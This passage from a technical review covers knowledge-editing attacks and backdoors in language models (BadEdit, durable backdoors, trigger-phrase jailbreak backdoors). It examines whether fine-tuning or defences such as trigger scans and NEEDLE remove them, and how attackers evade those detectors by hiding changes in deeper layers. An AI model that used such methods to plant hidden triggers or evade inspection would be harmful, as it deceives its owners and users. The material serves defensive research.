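| Llama 2, MEMIT, CounterFact | 11.4% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 23.5% | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 15.0% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
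| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT, zsRE | 32.8% | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |

DoRA usually came within a few points of LoRA.

The first row shows one of the largest losses under LoRA, from 93.23% to 50.45%. An unedited Llama 2 given the same training scored 46.9%, so the training removed nearly all of the edits' effect. On CounterFact, about half of the effect remained. On rephrased CounterFact prompts, the trained model preferred the planted answer 42.5% of the time, almost the same as the 41.6% for the never-edited model. A repairer who tested only rephrasings would conclude that the edits were gone, although the model still preferred the planted answer on half of the attacker's own prompts.

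Full fine-tuning left GPT-J's edits almost unchanged, but it also taught the model very little of the new task. A never-edited GPT-J averaged 37% on the eight commonsense tests after full fine-tuning, about what guessing would score, and 64% after LoRA. The edits' survival here is therefore weak evidence that edits would survive full fine-tuning that teaches the model its task.

In Llama 2, full fine-tuning removed about half of the CounterFact edits, but it did so by largely destroying the model's knowledge of these facts, whether or not they had been edited. After the same training, an unedited Llama 2 rated the false answer above the true one in 45% of cases, up from 11%. Its score on prompts about similar subjects fell from 91% to 50%, which is chance level.

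On zsRE, edited models lost an average of 38% of their success rate after full fine-tuning and about 29% after LoRA or DoRA. The loss after full fine-tuning was under 5% in GPT-J and 74% in Llama 2, so the average doesn't predict what will happen in a particular model. Two other patterns are a little more consistent. Larger batches of edits usually lost more. For example, MEMIT edits to GPT-J lost 10, 15 and 30 points after LoRA as the batch grew from 100 to 10,000 facts. AlphaEdit edits also usually lost more than MEMIT edits, though not in GPT-J on CounterFact. MEND edits, which Cheng and colleagues tested only with DoRA, lost 17 to 19 points on zsRE in each of the three older models.

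Cheng and colleagues also repeated six of the tests with HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, in place of the commonsense questions. The edits did worse in five of the six, by up to 14 points. The researchers suggest that training data rich in facts may erode edits faster, but say that poorly chosen training settings could also explain the gap.

The results for Llama 3.1, the newest model they trained, are unusable because some of the reported success rates are impossible. One is −2.31%. Two others, 92.12% and 84.43%, are for 100 CounterFact edits, where the rate must be a whole-number percentage.

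### Counting the edits that flip

Fine-tuning may break some edits while others start to work, and these changes can offset each other in the overall success rate. Cheng and colleagues therefore introduce the Edit Flip Ratio, the share of edits that succeed right after editing but fail after fine-tuning. In their text they divide by the number of successful edits, but in their formula they divide by the number of all edits. The difference is small when nearly every edit succeeds.

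In GPT-J, the highest ratio of flipped edits was 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits from zsRE followed by LoRA. The success rate in the same test fell by more, 39.84 points, because the two figures use different criteria. An edit flips only when the original answer becomes more probable than the inserted one, whereas success on zsRE requires the inserted answer to be the most probable of all. So in at least 14% of cases, a third answer must have become the most probable while the inserted answer still ranked above the original.

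Other ratios are harder to accept, so the ratios are best treated as rough. After 10,000 MEMIT edits from CounterFact followed by LoRA training, GPT-J still gave the planted object a higher probability than the original in 94.34% of cases. At most 5.66% of the edits can have flipped, but the published ratio is 22.39%. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits from zsRE followed by DoRA training, the success rate fell by 66 points, but the published ratio is zero.

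### Erased answers that did not return

Neither the success rate nor the flip ratio shows what the model outputs after it stops giving the planted answer. Cheng and colleagues examined this in a small set of examples.

| Prompt | Original model | Inserted answer | After editing | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laurent Cars was employed in | Paris | Philadelphia | Philadelphia | London |
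| Savdhaan India @ 11, formulated in | India | Poland | Poland | India |
| Which family does Ramalinaceae belong to? | Lamiales | Lecanorales | Lecanorales | Ramalinaceae |
| Official religion of Edwin of Northumbria is | Christianity | Islam | Islam | Islam |
| Native language of Symeon of Polotsk is | Russian | French | Russian | French |

Only the second example is a restoration. In the first, training removed "Philadelphia", but the model then answered "London" instead of its original answer, "Paris". In the third, the model repeated a word from the question.

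In the last example, the opposite happened. The edit had failed, and the model still answered "Russian" until training on unrelated data made it give the planted answer, "French". Full fine-tuning also raised GPT-2 XL's overall edit success rate by 3.37 points after 1,000 MEMIT edits from zsRE. Presumably the failed edit had made the planted answer more likely but not the most likely, and training then weakened the answers ranked above it. Anyone who checks a downloaded model for false answers therefore has to check again after fine-tuning it.

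Cheng and colleagues noticed that the surviving and late-emerging answers tend to be common words, such as "English" and "Islam", while training more often erased rare ones such as "Lecanorales". They picked the examples by hand and present this pattern as a hypothesis.

The ROME formula helps explain why unrelated training removes answers without restoring them. The edited matrix is W' = W + g aᵀ, where g is the gap between the planted value and the old one. If training adds a matrix T, the edited key k\* now returns v\* + Tk\*. Restoring the old value would require Tk\* = −g. In plain gradient descent, each training token adds a column times the row of its own key, so

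T = −η(δ₁k₁ᵀ + δ₂k₂ᵀ + …) and Tk\* = −η(δ₁(k₁ᵀk\*) + δ₂(k₂ᵀk\*) + …)

where η is the learning rate, kᵢ is the key of the i-th training token, and δᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output for that token. Every token whose key overlaps with k\* pushes the edited fact's value a little, and always in the direction that suits that token. Commonsense questions contain nothing about where Laurent Cars worked, so the pushes have no reason to add up to −g. They can easily carry the value far enough from v\* to lose "Philadelphia" without bringing it anywhere near "Paris".

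### Edited facts and facts from pretraining

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget things it learned in pretraining, the original training on a large body of text. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared this with the forgetting of edits. They chose 50 facts that a model knew with confidence and replaced them with false ones, and left another 100 well-known facts unedited. After each edit, they fine-tuned the model and checked whether the first meaningful word of its answer had changed.

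To keep the training data unrelated to the edits, the experiment excluded every text that contained a content word from the edited prompts or their true answers. Training continued until each model reached the same score on its new task, so that an edit could not look durable merely because its model had learned less.

The table shows the facts that Llama 3 8B retained after instruction tuning, which trains a model on pairs of requests and good replies. MALMEN, a method related to MEND, can insert many facts at once.

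| Facts | ROME | Fine-tuning one layer | MALMEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 37.4% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| From pretraining | 82.4% | 83.1% | 81.7% |

Instruction tuning removed more than 60% of the ROME edits but under a fifth of the pretraining facts. In GPT-2 XL, ROME had given the planted answers a probability above 99%, far higher than the model gave the facts it had learned in pretraining. A high probability right after an edit therefore doesn't indicate that the edit will last.

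The comparison is imperfect. GPT-2 XL had already lost about 20% of the pretraining facts after editing, before any fine-tuning, which is a lot for edits that Meng and colleagues found to have small side effects. MALMEN's good result may also come from which layers it edits rather than how it edits them, since Wen and Zhang had it change the last six layers, whereas ROME changed layer 6.

Their other experiments, on GPT-2 XL, used web text, film reviews and short factual statements as training data. MEMIT edits, inserted ten at a time, survived less well than ROME edits. ROME edits survived poorly after training on web text, film reviews and instruction data, but better than the other edits after training on 3,000 factual statements in the same style as the edited prompts. Wen and Zhang conjecture that ROME ties a fact to that style of prompt, so training on similar text preserves it. If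 so, ordinary prose would be better than factual statements for removing a ROME edit.

The probabilities of single facts were also tracked during training on web text. In one case, a ROME edit had made GPT-2 XL name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5.

| Stage | Three most probable next tokens |
|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20%, "the" 11% |
| After the edit | Apple 99%, Nokia 0.4%, Google 0.1% |
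| After 0.8 epochs | Intel 18%, Apple 13%, IBM 6% |
| After 2 epochs | Intel 25%, Nokia 15%, Google 8% |

"Apple" had dropped out of the top three by 1.6 epochs, but "Microsoft" never returned to it. Across the 50 facts, the model rarely returned to its original answer and usually settled on another answer of the same type. A user would see a fluent sentence containing a new falsehood that the attacker didn't choose and nobody would think to look for.

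Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME thoroughly erases the earlier knowledge. But in deletion experiments on the same model, Youssef and colleagues' repair usually brought back the original next token after a ROME edit, so most of what produced that token must still have been in the weights. Unrelated training weakens the planted value without restoring the old one.

### Training only some layers

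If the edited layers are known, it seems sensible to concentrate the training there. In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues write that fine-tuning only the edited layers removes edits effectively and slightly reduces performance on the new task. They also report that training only the other layers removes more edits than training the whole model. The evidence is a test on Llama 2 after AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, but the numbers in it aren't comparable with each other. The next table sets them beside the Llama 2 results from elsewhere in the paper. Ranges cover LoRA and DoRA.

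| State of the model | Layer test, 100 edits | Main results for Llama 2, 100 edits | Layer test, 1,000 edits | Main results for Llama 2, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 96% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Then trained in all layers | 98% | 61–66% | 91% | 52–57% |
| Then trained only in edited layers | 66% | none | 58% | none |
| Then trained only in other layers | 72% | none | 60% | none |

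The figures for training all layers, 98.00% and 90.55%, are identical to the paper's figures for GPT-2 XL after DoRA, as are the corresponding scores on rephrased prompts and similar subjects. The layer test's figures for the unedited model are also GPT-2 XL's. The results for training only some layers look like Llama 2's, because their scores on similar subjects are in Llama 2's range and above GPT-2 XL's. Cheng and colleagues therefore seem to have compared GPT-2 XL with all layers trained to Llama 2 with only some layers trained.

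The advantage disappears in a comparison with Llama 2's own DoRA results of 61% and 57%. Training only the edited layers or only the unedited layers left slightly more edits in place than training every layer. With 1,000 edits, all three approaches ended between 57% and 60%.

A smaller test on GPT-J in the appendix also does not support the claim. After 100 MEMIT edits from zsRE, the success rate was 99% before training, 90% after training all layers, 96% after training only the edited layers and 86% after training only the others. After 100 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, it was 100% before training and after it, whichever layers were trained. In their conclusion, Cheng and colleagues contradict their abstract by writing that tuning the edited layers does not help to remove covert edits.

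Llama 2 averaged 82% on the eight commonsense tests when all layers were trained and 65% when only the edited layers were. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending to a description, its score fell from 90% to 29%, not far above guessing.

Wen and Zhang provide better evidence that the edited layer matters, though only for single edits in GPT-2 XL. They edited layer 10 and then trained only five neighbouring layers at a time, moving this window through the model. The edits decayed most when the window was centred on layer 10. In another test, they edited layer 1 and trained only the layers above a threshold. The higher the threshold, the more edits survived, and when they trained only the layers above layer 40 of 48, edited facts lasted as well as pretraining facts. Someone trying to reverse an edit would instead want to include the edited layer in the training.

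This is consistent with the GPT-J result, in which training the other layers also eroded edits. Those layers included some below the edited ones, and training them changes the key that reaches the edited matrix. Suppose the edited subject has the key k\* = (10, 1), where the first position is one that many subjects share and the second is specific to this one. ROME turns its row vector a away from the shared position, so let a be (0, 1), which gives aᵀk\* = 1. If training in a lower layer moves the key to (10, 0.5), the key has changed by only 5% of its length, but aᵀk is now 0.5, so the matrix returns only half of the planted gap. Such a shift would barely affect a fact from pretraining, which doesn't depend on one narrow direction in one matrix. Training only higher layers doesn't change the key, which is why it leaves an edit intact as long as those layers keep using its value in the same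 way.

### Why AlphaEdit edits may fade faster

Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered Llama 2's edit success rate by about 10 points when the model had received 100 MEMIT edits from zsRE, and by 35 points when it had received 100 AlphaEdit edits. Cheng and colleagues also measured, layer by layer, how far the models' internal activations drifted and how similar their directions were. They conjecture that AlphaEdit's weakness may come from projecting each update onto the null space, the directions that preserved facts hardly use.

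The formula for a single AlphaEdit edit makes this plausible. The projection that keeps the update out of the largest singular components also makes the whole edit depend on Pk\*, the part of the key that lies in the rarely used directions. This part can be small, as in the example with the key (10, 1), so a minor shift in the key would weaken the edit a lot. Fine-tuning also has no such projection, so it can change the weights in those same directions.

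The activation measurements show what happens during training but don't isolate the cause. Isolating it would require comparing AlphaEdit with and without the projection, in the same layers and with updates of the same size. MEMIT is close to AlphaEdit without the projection, but it differs in other ways too. The conjecture also has to account for GPT-J, where 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact survived LoRA fine-tuning with no loss.

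### What editing does to the training that follows

Edits can also interfere with later training. Cheng and colleagues compared 144 edited and fine-tuned models with models that received the same training without edits, and 122 of the edited ones did worse on the commonsense tests. The worst case was Llama 2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, which scored 36% after LoRA, compared with 80% without the edits. This may have been a failed training run, since DoRA brought a model with the same kind of edits to 82%. Still, the general pattern suggests that fine-tuning a tampered model may leave it somewhat worse at other tasks, even if it removes the edits.

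### Training on the correct facts

A repairer who knows which facts the attacker changed could fine-tune the model on correct statements about them, for example "The Space Needle is located in the city of Seattle". Unlike unrelated data, these push the value in a useful direction. The danger is to everything else. A gradient update follows the token's key directly, without the C⁻¹ by which ROME protects other facts. If training returned the edited key exactly to its old value, the result would be the counter-edit with the wrong C:

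W'' = W + g(a − b)ᵀ, with b = k\*/(k\*ᵀk\*)

With the key (10, 1) and a = (0, 1) again, b is about (0.099, 0.010). The attack didn't change the output for another subject with key (10, 0), because aᵀk is zero, but the repair moves that output by 99% of the planted gap, in the opposite direction. The damage would be smaller in real training, which spreads the change over many matrices, and real keys overlap less neatly. But Meng and colleagues found this kind of harm to similar subjects when they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on single false statements.

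The repairer may be able to reduce this by training differently. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* argues that fine-tuning got its bad reputation as an editing method because researchers trained on each fact until the model had learned it before moving on to the next. This overtrains the model on each fact and makes the facts interfere with one another. In controlled experiments, going through all the facts repeatedly in small mixed batches, as in ordinary training, worked substantially better. A repairer could add unedited facts to the same batches, with the model's current answers as targets, to resist a push like the one on (10, 0).

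Those experiments concern writing new facts into a model. The closest to a repair is the fine-tuning baseline in Li and colleagues' Round-Edit experiment, which lowered the probability of nearly all the other correct answers on GPT-J. Mixed batches might do better, but they would still train the model to give the true answers, whatever it had said before.

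## Planted behaviour that survives repair

Training on unrelated data erodes many planted facts but can leave a backdoor fully working. An owner can fine-tune a model and test it thoroughly without seeing the attacker's output unless the trigger happens to come up. Researchers usually call a repair successful if the attack success rate falls and accuracy on ordinary inputs holds. These criteria cover only removal of the backdoor. To be restored, the model would also have to answer triggered inputs as it did before the attack, when the trigger was just an odd word in the text.

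### BadEdit after clean fine-tuning

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapted knowledge editing to plant backdoors. It attaches the attacker's output to the keys that a trigger word produces, whereas a factual edit attaches a new value to one subject's key. In the main tests, on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the trigger made the models call every film review negative, classify every news story as sports, name Hungarian as everyone's mother tongue, or write negatively about any topic.

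The researchers then tried to train the backdoors away. For film reviews and news stories, they fine-tuned all the weights for three epochs on the task's full clean training set (67,349 examples for the reviews). For the other two tasks, they used instruction tuning. The table gives the attack success rate before and after this training.

| Task | Clean training | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
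| Film reviews | Same task | 100% → 100% | 100% → 89% |
| News stories | Same task | 100% → 100% | 100% → 85% |
| Mother tongue | Instruction tuning | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Opinions | Instruction tuning | 96% → 83% | 97% → 84% |

The same training reduced BadNet, which trains a backdoor into the model with poisoned examples, to 22% or less on every task. This comparison favours BadEdit, because BadNet had only the same 15 examples and normally needs more than a thousand.

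The paper tests no other repair, but it shows that the film-review backdoor was sensitive to wording. When the prompt offered "Bad" as the label instead of "Negative", the attack success rate fell to 61% in GPT-2 XL and 58% in GPT-J, a larger drop than tens of thousands of clean reviews had caused.

BadEdit also worked in Llama 2 and Falcon, with success rates above 90%, but the researchers tested its survival only in the two GPT models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that weight-editing attacks that succeed on earlier models are much less effective on recent open ones.

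Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, ran BadEdit on three small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Its success rate on film reviews was 49% to 69% before clean fine-tuning and 48% to 54% afterwards. They concluded that the backdoor had a low success rate but persisted strongly. However, a clean model would also score about 50% if they kept BadEdit's original target, the label "negative", and counted all reviews, because about half the reviews are negative. Their tables don't include a clean model's score, so the edit may have had almost no effect even before fine-tuning.

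### Why clean data can miss the trigger

Each step of plain gradient descent changes an MLP matrix by a sum of terms, each a gradient column δᵢ times the key kᵢ of a training token. With learning rate η, the step changes the output for the trigger's key t by −η(δ₁(k₁ᵀt) + δ₂(k₂ᵀt) + …). When t is orthogonal to every training key, every product kᵢᵀt is zero and the output stays exactly as the attacker left it. Longer training makes no difference, because each further step adds more multiples of the same keys.

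Real keys have a lot in common, so a trigger's key is never exactly orthogonal to the others. The argument still holds for the part of the key that only the trigger adds. Suppose an ordinary review produces the key (10, 0) and the same review with the trigger produces (10, 1). The first output position favours the correct answer and the second favours the attacker's. The original matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 0]], and the attacker adds 30 to the entry in the second row and second column. The repairer then trains on one ordinary review, with gradient (−1, 0.5) and a learning rate of 0.01.

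| State of the matrix | Output for the ordinary key (10, 0) | Output for the triggered key (10, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| After the attack | (10, 0) | (10, 30) |
| After one clean training step | (11, −0.5) | (11, 29.5) |

The step changes only the first column of the matrix. The difference between the triggered and ordinary outputs is (0, 30) both before and after the step, and no number of ordinary reviews would change it.

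Clean training weakens the attack indirectly, by strengthening the correct answer for every review. In the example, one step cut the lead of the attacker's answer from 20 to 18.5, so 14 such steps would break the backdoor. But gradients shrink once the model gets ordinary reviews right, which may happen before the lead is gone.

This account leaves out several things that can change the trigger's output. One is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including those that store the backdoor and those that store the original knowledge. The effect is tiny at the settings used for BadEdit. With a learning rate of 0.00002, a common decay setting of 0.01 and about 6,300 steps, the weights shrink by roughly 0.1%.

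The optimiser matters more. Li, Li and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each gradient entry separately, so the update is no longer a sum of columns times keys. For instance, the training key (2, −1) is orthogonal to the trigger key (1, 2). Adam's first step turns the row (2, −1) into roughly (1, −1), which is not orthogonal to (1, 2), so the output for the trigger changes.

Training also changes the other layers, including the lower ones that produce the trigger's key, and overlap between keys adds to the effect, so orthogonality alone doesn't guarantee that an edit will last. AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, for example, faded. A BadEdit backdoor may last longer than a factual edit because it ties the attacker's output to the trigger in several contexts, which could make it less sensitive to a small shift in any one key.

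The kind of training data matters more for repair than the amount. Another 67,000 ordinary reviews would add little, but a few hundred reviews containing the trigger would produce keys that reach the planted part of the matrix. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a method of this kind, which inserts the known trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give its normal answers.

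Training needs ordinary examples alongside the triggered ones. In the 2 × 2 example, a training step on the triggered key (10, 1) changes the first column ten times as much as the second, because the key's first entry is ten times its second. If the model were trained on triggered reviews alone, it would mostly become less likely to call any review negative. Genuine negative reviews in the same batch counteract the change to the first column, while the second column, which holds the backdoor, keeps falling.

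If the trigger is unknown, the repairer can only try training on a wider range of inputs, such as text full of rare words, code and other languages. Li, Li and colleagues used rare words as triggers so that clean training would not remove the backdoor. It is still unknown whether training on deliberately unusual text would remove such backdoors.

### The claim that fine-tuning is enough

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, had reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They tested image classifiers, in which the trigger is a pattern added to a picture. Fine-tuning a whole backdoored encoder, a network that turns images into vectors for a later classifier, cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 12.7% in one epoch. For a pretrained classifier adapted to a new set of pictures, 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning cut the rate from 94.5%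 to 22.1%.

Ordinary fine-tuning did not always work on a classifier already in use for its final task, so the paper's title overstates its effect. For such classifiers, the researchers devised a schedule that repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, because high rates made the model forget the trigger and low rates preserved its accuracy. Three epochs on this schedule cut the 94.5% to 9.6%.

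Sha and colleagues reduced one backdoor's success rate from 95.4% to 7.3%, then let the attacker train the backdoor in again. The rate returned to 93.5% within two epochs, while a model that had never had the backdoor needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. Some of the attack had therefore stayed in the weights after the repair.

The gradient argument suggests why planted behaviour may be easier to remove from image models. Every ordinary picture contains values for the pixels that the trigger changes, so clean training always uses the parts of the network that process them, but a rare trigger word may never occur in the clean text.

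Results on language models vary more. Li, Liu and colleagues trained a backdoor into five small models, so that a long phrase in the style of Shakespeare made them comply with harmful requests. Then they realigned the models by training them on 50 examples of refusals. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Model | Without trigger: before → after | With trigger: before → after |
|---|---|---|
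| Qwen 4B, instruction-tuned | 0% → 0% | 56% → 6% |
| Qwen 4B | 0% → 0% | 64% → 72% |
| Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 0% → 0% | 82% → 88% |
| Llama 3B | 10% → 100% | 96% → 100% |
| Llama 1B | 78% → 70% | 84% → 86% |

The repair nearly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. The small increases may be noise. Every figure is a multiple of two, which suggests a test of 50 requests, where a two-point rise would be a single request. The result for the 3B Llama model is too large to be noise. After training on refusals, it complied with every harmful request, with or without the trigger, so a test that only compared its behaviour with and without the trigger would find no difference.

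### Backdoors built to last

Cui and colleagues also created a backdoor designed to survive later training, and compared it with BadNet. They fine-tuned each backdoored model on clean film reviews, the task the attacker had targeted, and then on programming and mathematics problems. After the clean reviews, BadNet's success rate fell from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, from 46% to zero in a larger one, and from 87% to 4% in the third. The new backdoor's success rate stayed at 100% in all three, and was still 99% or 100% after the programming and mathematics training.

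The attack works because training on the ordinary task tends to strengthen the backdoor too. To a first approximation, a training step on clean data changes the loss on triggered inputs by −η times the dot product of the clean-input and triggered-input gradients, where η is the learning rate. The step therefore strengthens the backdoor if the gradients are aligned, weakens it if they are opposed, and leaves it unchanged if they are orthogonal. Cui and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.60 between the two gradients for their own backdoor and 0.20 for BadNet.

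This explains the ranking of the two attacks better than it explains the numbers. Under the approximation, even 0.20 should have strengthened BadNet slightly, but BadNet lost 30 points. A gradient measured at one moment is weak evidence about the effect of thousands of later steps, and the comparison covers only two triggers.

Only one setting weakened the durable backdoor, and it also made the model worse at judging film reviews. The standard procedure included some film reviews in the programming and mathematics training so that the model wouldn't forget how to judge them. When Cui and colleagues left the reviews out, attack success in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell to 67%, and accuracy on reviews fell to 81%. Putting them back raised accuracy to 88% and attack success to 100%. Freezing some of the parameters also left attack success at 100%, with 95% accuracy on reviews, but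 the model solved fewer than 10% of the programming problems.

The usual advice for repairing a model is to mix in data from the old task to protect useful knowledge, but here that also protected the attack. Deliberately making the model forget the task and relearn it from clean data might work better, though the backdoor still remained at 67%. The experiments used models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

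Later fine-tuning can also remove legitimate corrections. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) attributes the fragility of edits to how editors insert them, often in a single layer and from a single phrasing, whereas pretraining presents a fact in many phrasings and probably stores it across several layers. Freezing the edited layer during later training helps a correction last, but it would protect an attacker's edit in that layer just as well.

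### Finding the trigger with a reference model

If clean training can't reach an unknown trigger, the repairer has to find the trigger first. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, presents a way to find it by comparing the suspect model with a trusted one. KSTER similarly recovers edited subjects from the difference D between two versions of a model, but Khilar's backdoors were trained in rather than edited in. Khilar fine-tuned small language models on questions about capital cities in which the user suggests an answer. Normally the models gave the right city whatever the user suggested. If a phrase such as "Zenith protocol:" came first, they agreed with the user, so a model might name Quito as the capital of Peru. An eighth of the training examples contained the trigger, and others paired similarly worded decoy phrases with honest answers.

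For each word or word piece in the vocabulary, the method calculates how strongly the difference in weights changes the way the early layers process it. Raw scores are nearly useless because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to amplify the same words. The scores of two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. The method therefore compares each word's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models and picks the word that stands out most. On backdoors that Khilar created after finalizing the method, the top word was part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases.

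The repair then makes the first six layers insensitive to the chosen word. In its simplest form, with e as the word's direction scaled to length one, the edit is

W' = W(I − eeᵀ)

The edited matrix returns zero for e and the same output as before for any input at right angles to it.

Khilar tested this on 17 backdoored models. A repaired model passed if its attack success rate was below 10%, its accuracy on two kinds of ordinary question was within five points of its earlier level, and its perplexity was within 5%.

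| Repair | Attack success | Accuracy without the trigger | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | none |
| One epoch of clean fine-tuning | 99% | 87% | 0 |
| Edit, with a clean fine-tuned model as reference | 14% | 82% | 14 |
| Edit, with the base model as reference | 22% | 82% | 11 |
| Same edit on a random word | 65% | 84% | 0 |
| Subtracting a general tendency to agree with users | 3% | 67% | 0 |

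One epoch is a short repair, and Li, Li and colleagues used three against BadEdit, so a longer or more aggressive repair might still work despite the 99% result. A clean fine-tuned model is probably a better reference than the base model because subtracting it also cancels the changes that any fine-tuning would make. The random-word result shows that part of the improvement comes simply from disturbing the early layers.

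The 14% average comes mostly from three of the 17 models. In two of them the method chose the wrong word, once a decoy and once "capital". The published averages imply that the backdoor kept its full strength in both, and that accuracy in the "capital" model fell below 10% because the edit had blocked a word that the questions depend on. In the third model, about a third of the attacks still worked. The backdoor was almost completely gone from the other 14. Anyone repairing a model should therefore check the chosen word before editing, which is easy to do by adding it to a few questions.

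Khilar used these 17 models while developing the method, so the removal rates may be optimistic. The test that gave the 14 of 14 result is fairer, but it measures only whether the method finds the trigger. All the models in the counted tests had fewer than 500 million parameters, and the task was artificial. The attack success rate counts only answers that repeat the user's wrong suggestion, so a model that answered a triggered question with a different wrong city would count as repaired.

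Khilar reset every weight that the scan covers to its value in the base model, but the backdoor attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The behaviour was spread redundantly over roughly the first eight layers, whereas a ROME edit changes a single matrix. Restoring all the weights to their base-model values would remove the backdoor, but also everything useful the model learned in fine-tuning.

Once the trigger is known, changing the weights may be unnecessary. In a test on six other backdoors, deleting the recovered word from every prompt reduced average attack success to 5%, compared with 10% for the weight edit, and gave slightly better accuracy. Khilar therefore doesn't present the edit as the paper's main defence. The edit's one advantage is that it is part of the model, while a filter has to be installed wherever the model runs.

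### Removing a known trigger without a reference

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, is for cases where the repairer knows the trigger but has no clean model to compare with. It runs the backdoored model on prompts with and without the trigger and takes the difference between the average activations at each layer. After some adjustment and scaling to length one, this gives a backdoor direction b. Deleting b from the outputs of the attention and MLP matrices should stop those layers from producing it, much as deleting a singular component removes its output direction.

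But the backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Simply deleting it made the models more likely to comply with such requests. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, collects them as the columns of a matrix R, and applies

W' = W − u(bᵀW) / (uᵀu), with u = (I − RRᵀ)b

The vector u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. The edited matrix has no output along b because bᵀu equals uᵀu, and its output along the refusal directions stays the same because Rᵀu is zero.

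In a two-dimensional example with b = (0.8, 0.6) and a single refusal direction (1, 0), u is the part of b perpendicular to the refusal direction, (0, 0.6). For an output of (1, 0), which is pure refusal, plain deletion gives (0.36, −0.48), removing nearly two thirds of the refusal. NEEDLE gives (1, −1.33), which preserves the refusal but moves the output further overall. This side effect grows as b overlaps more with the refusal direction, because u gets shorter. A second update corrects the shifts that editing lower layers causes in higher ones.

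Kim and colleagues report that NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate among the defences they compared, including 0% on backdoors that insert malicious code, and the smallest KL divergence. They want the repaired model to answer a triggered prompt as the backdoored model answers the same prompt without the trigger, which is closer to restoration than a low attack success rate alone. But the backdoored model is still the attacker's, so if planting the backdoor also changed ordinary answers, NEEDLE is designed to preserve those changes.

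### Attackers who expect the defence

A defence that works on existing backdoors may fail once attackers know about it. Khilar tested whether attackers could evade the trigger-finding method by leaving some of the early layers untouched. The method still identified part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models, and in 10 of 12 when the attackers also disguised that they had avoided those layers.

The method found the trigger in none of 16 models where attackers had hidden the backdoor in deeper layers than it examines and filled the examined layers with innocuous changes. It also failed when the attacker trained the backdoor to keep the method's score low. In tests of two triggers at four settings each, it never ranked the trigger first, while attack success stayed at 100% and ordinary accuracy didn't change.

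Khilar did not test the weight edit against these attackers, but it would presumably fail too, because it needs the correct trigger word. The trigger was still detectable in the weights of all eight models trained to evade the score. In each, it ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines, and only the combined ranking missed it. A repairer could test the top word from each place instead of only the top word overall, but this would produce more false leads, and Khilar has not measured how many.

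Filtering inputs is another option. Cui and colleagues ran an existing detector on their durable backdoor, and it flagged 99% of triggered inputs but also 10% of clean ones. They did not test the detector against an attacker who had prepared for it.

Khilar cites proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who writes the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient examination of those weights will detect. Other theoretical work argues that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot do this. Editing is closer to writing the weights directly, but the proofs concern special constructions and networks much simpler than a language model, and none of the editing methods here uses those constructions. A full rollback to a trusted copy of the original model removes a backdoor whether or not anyone can find it.
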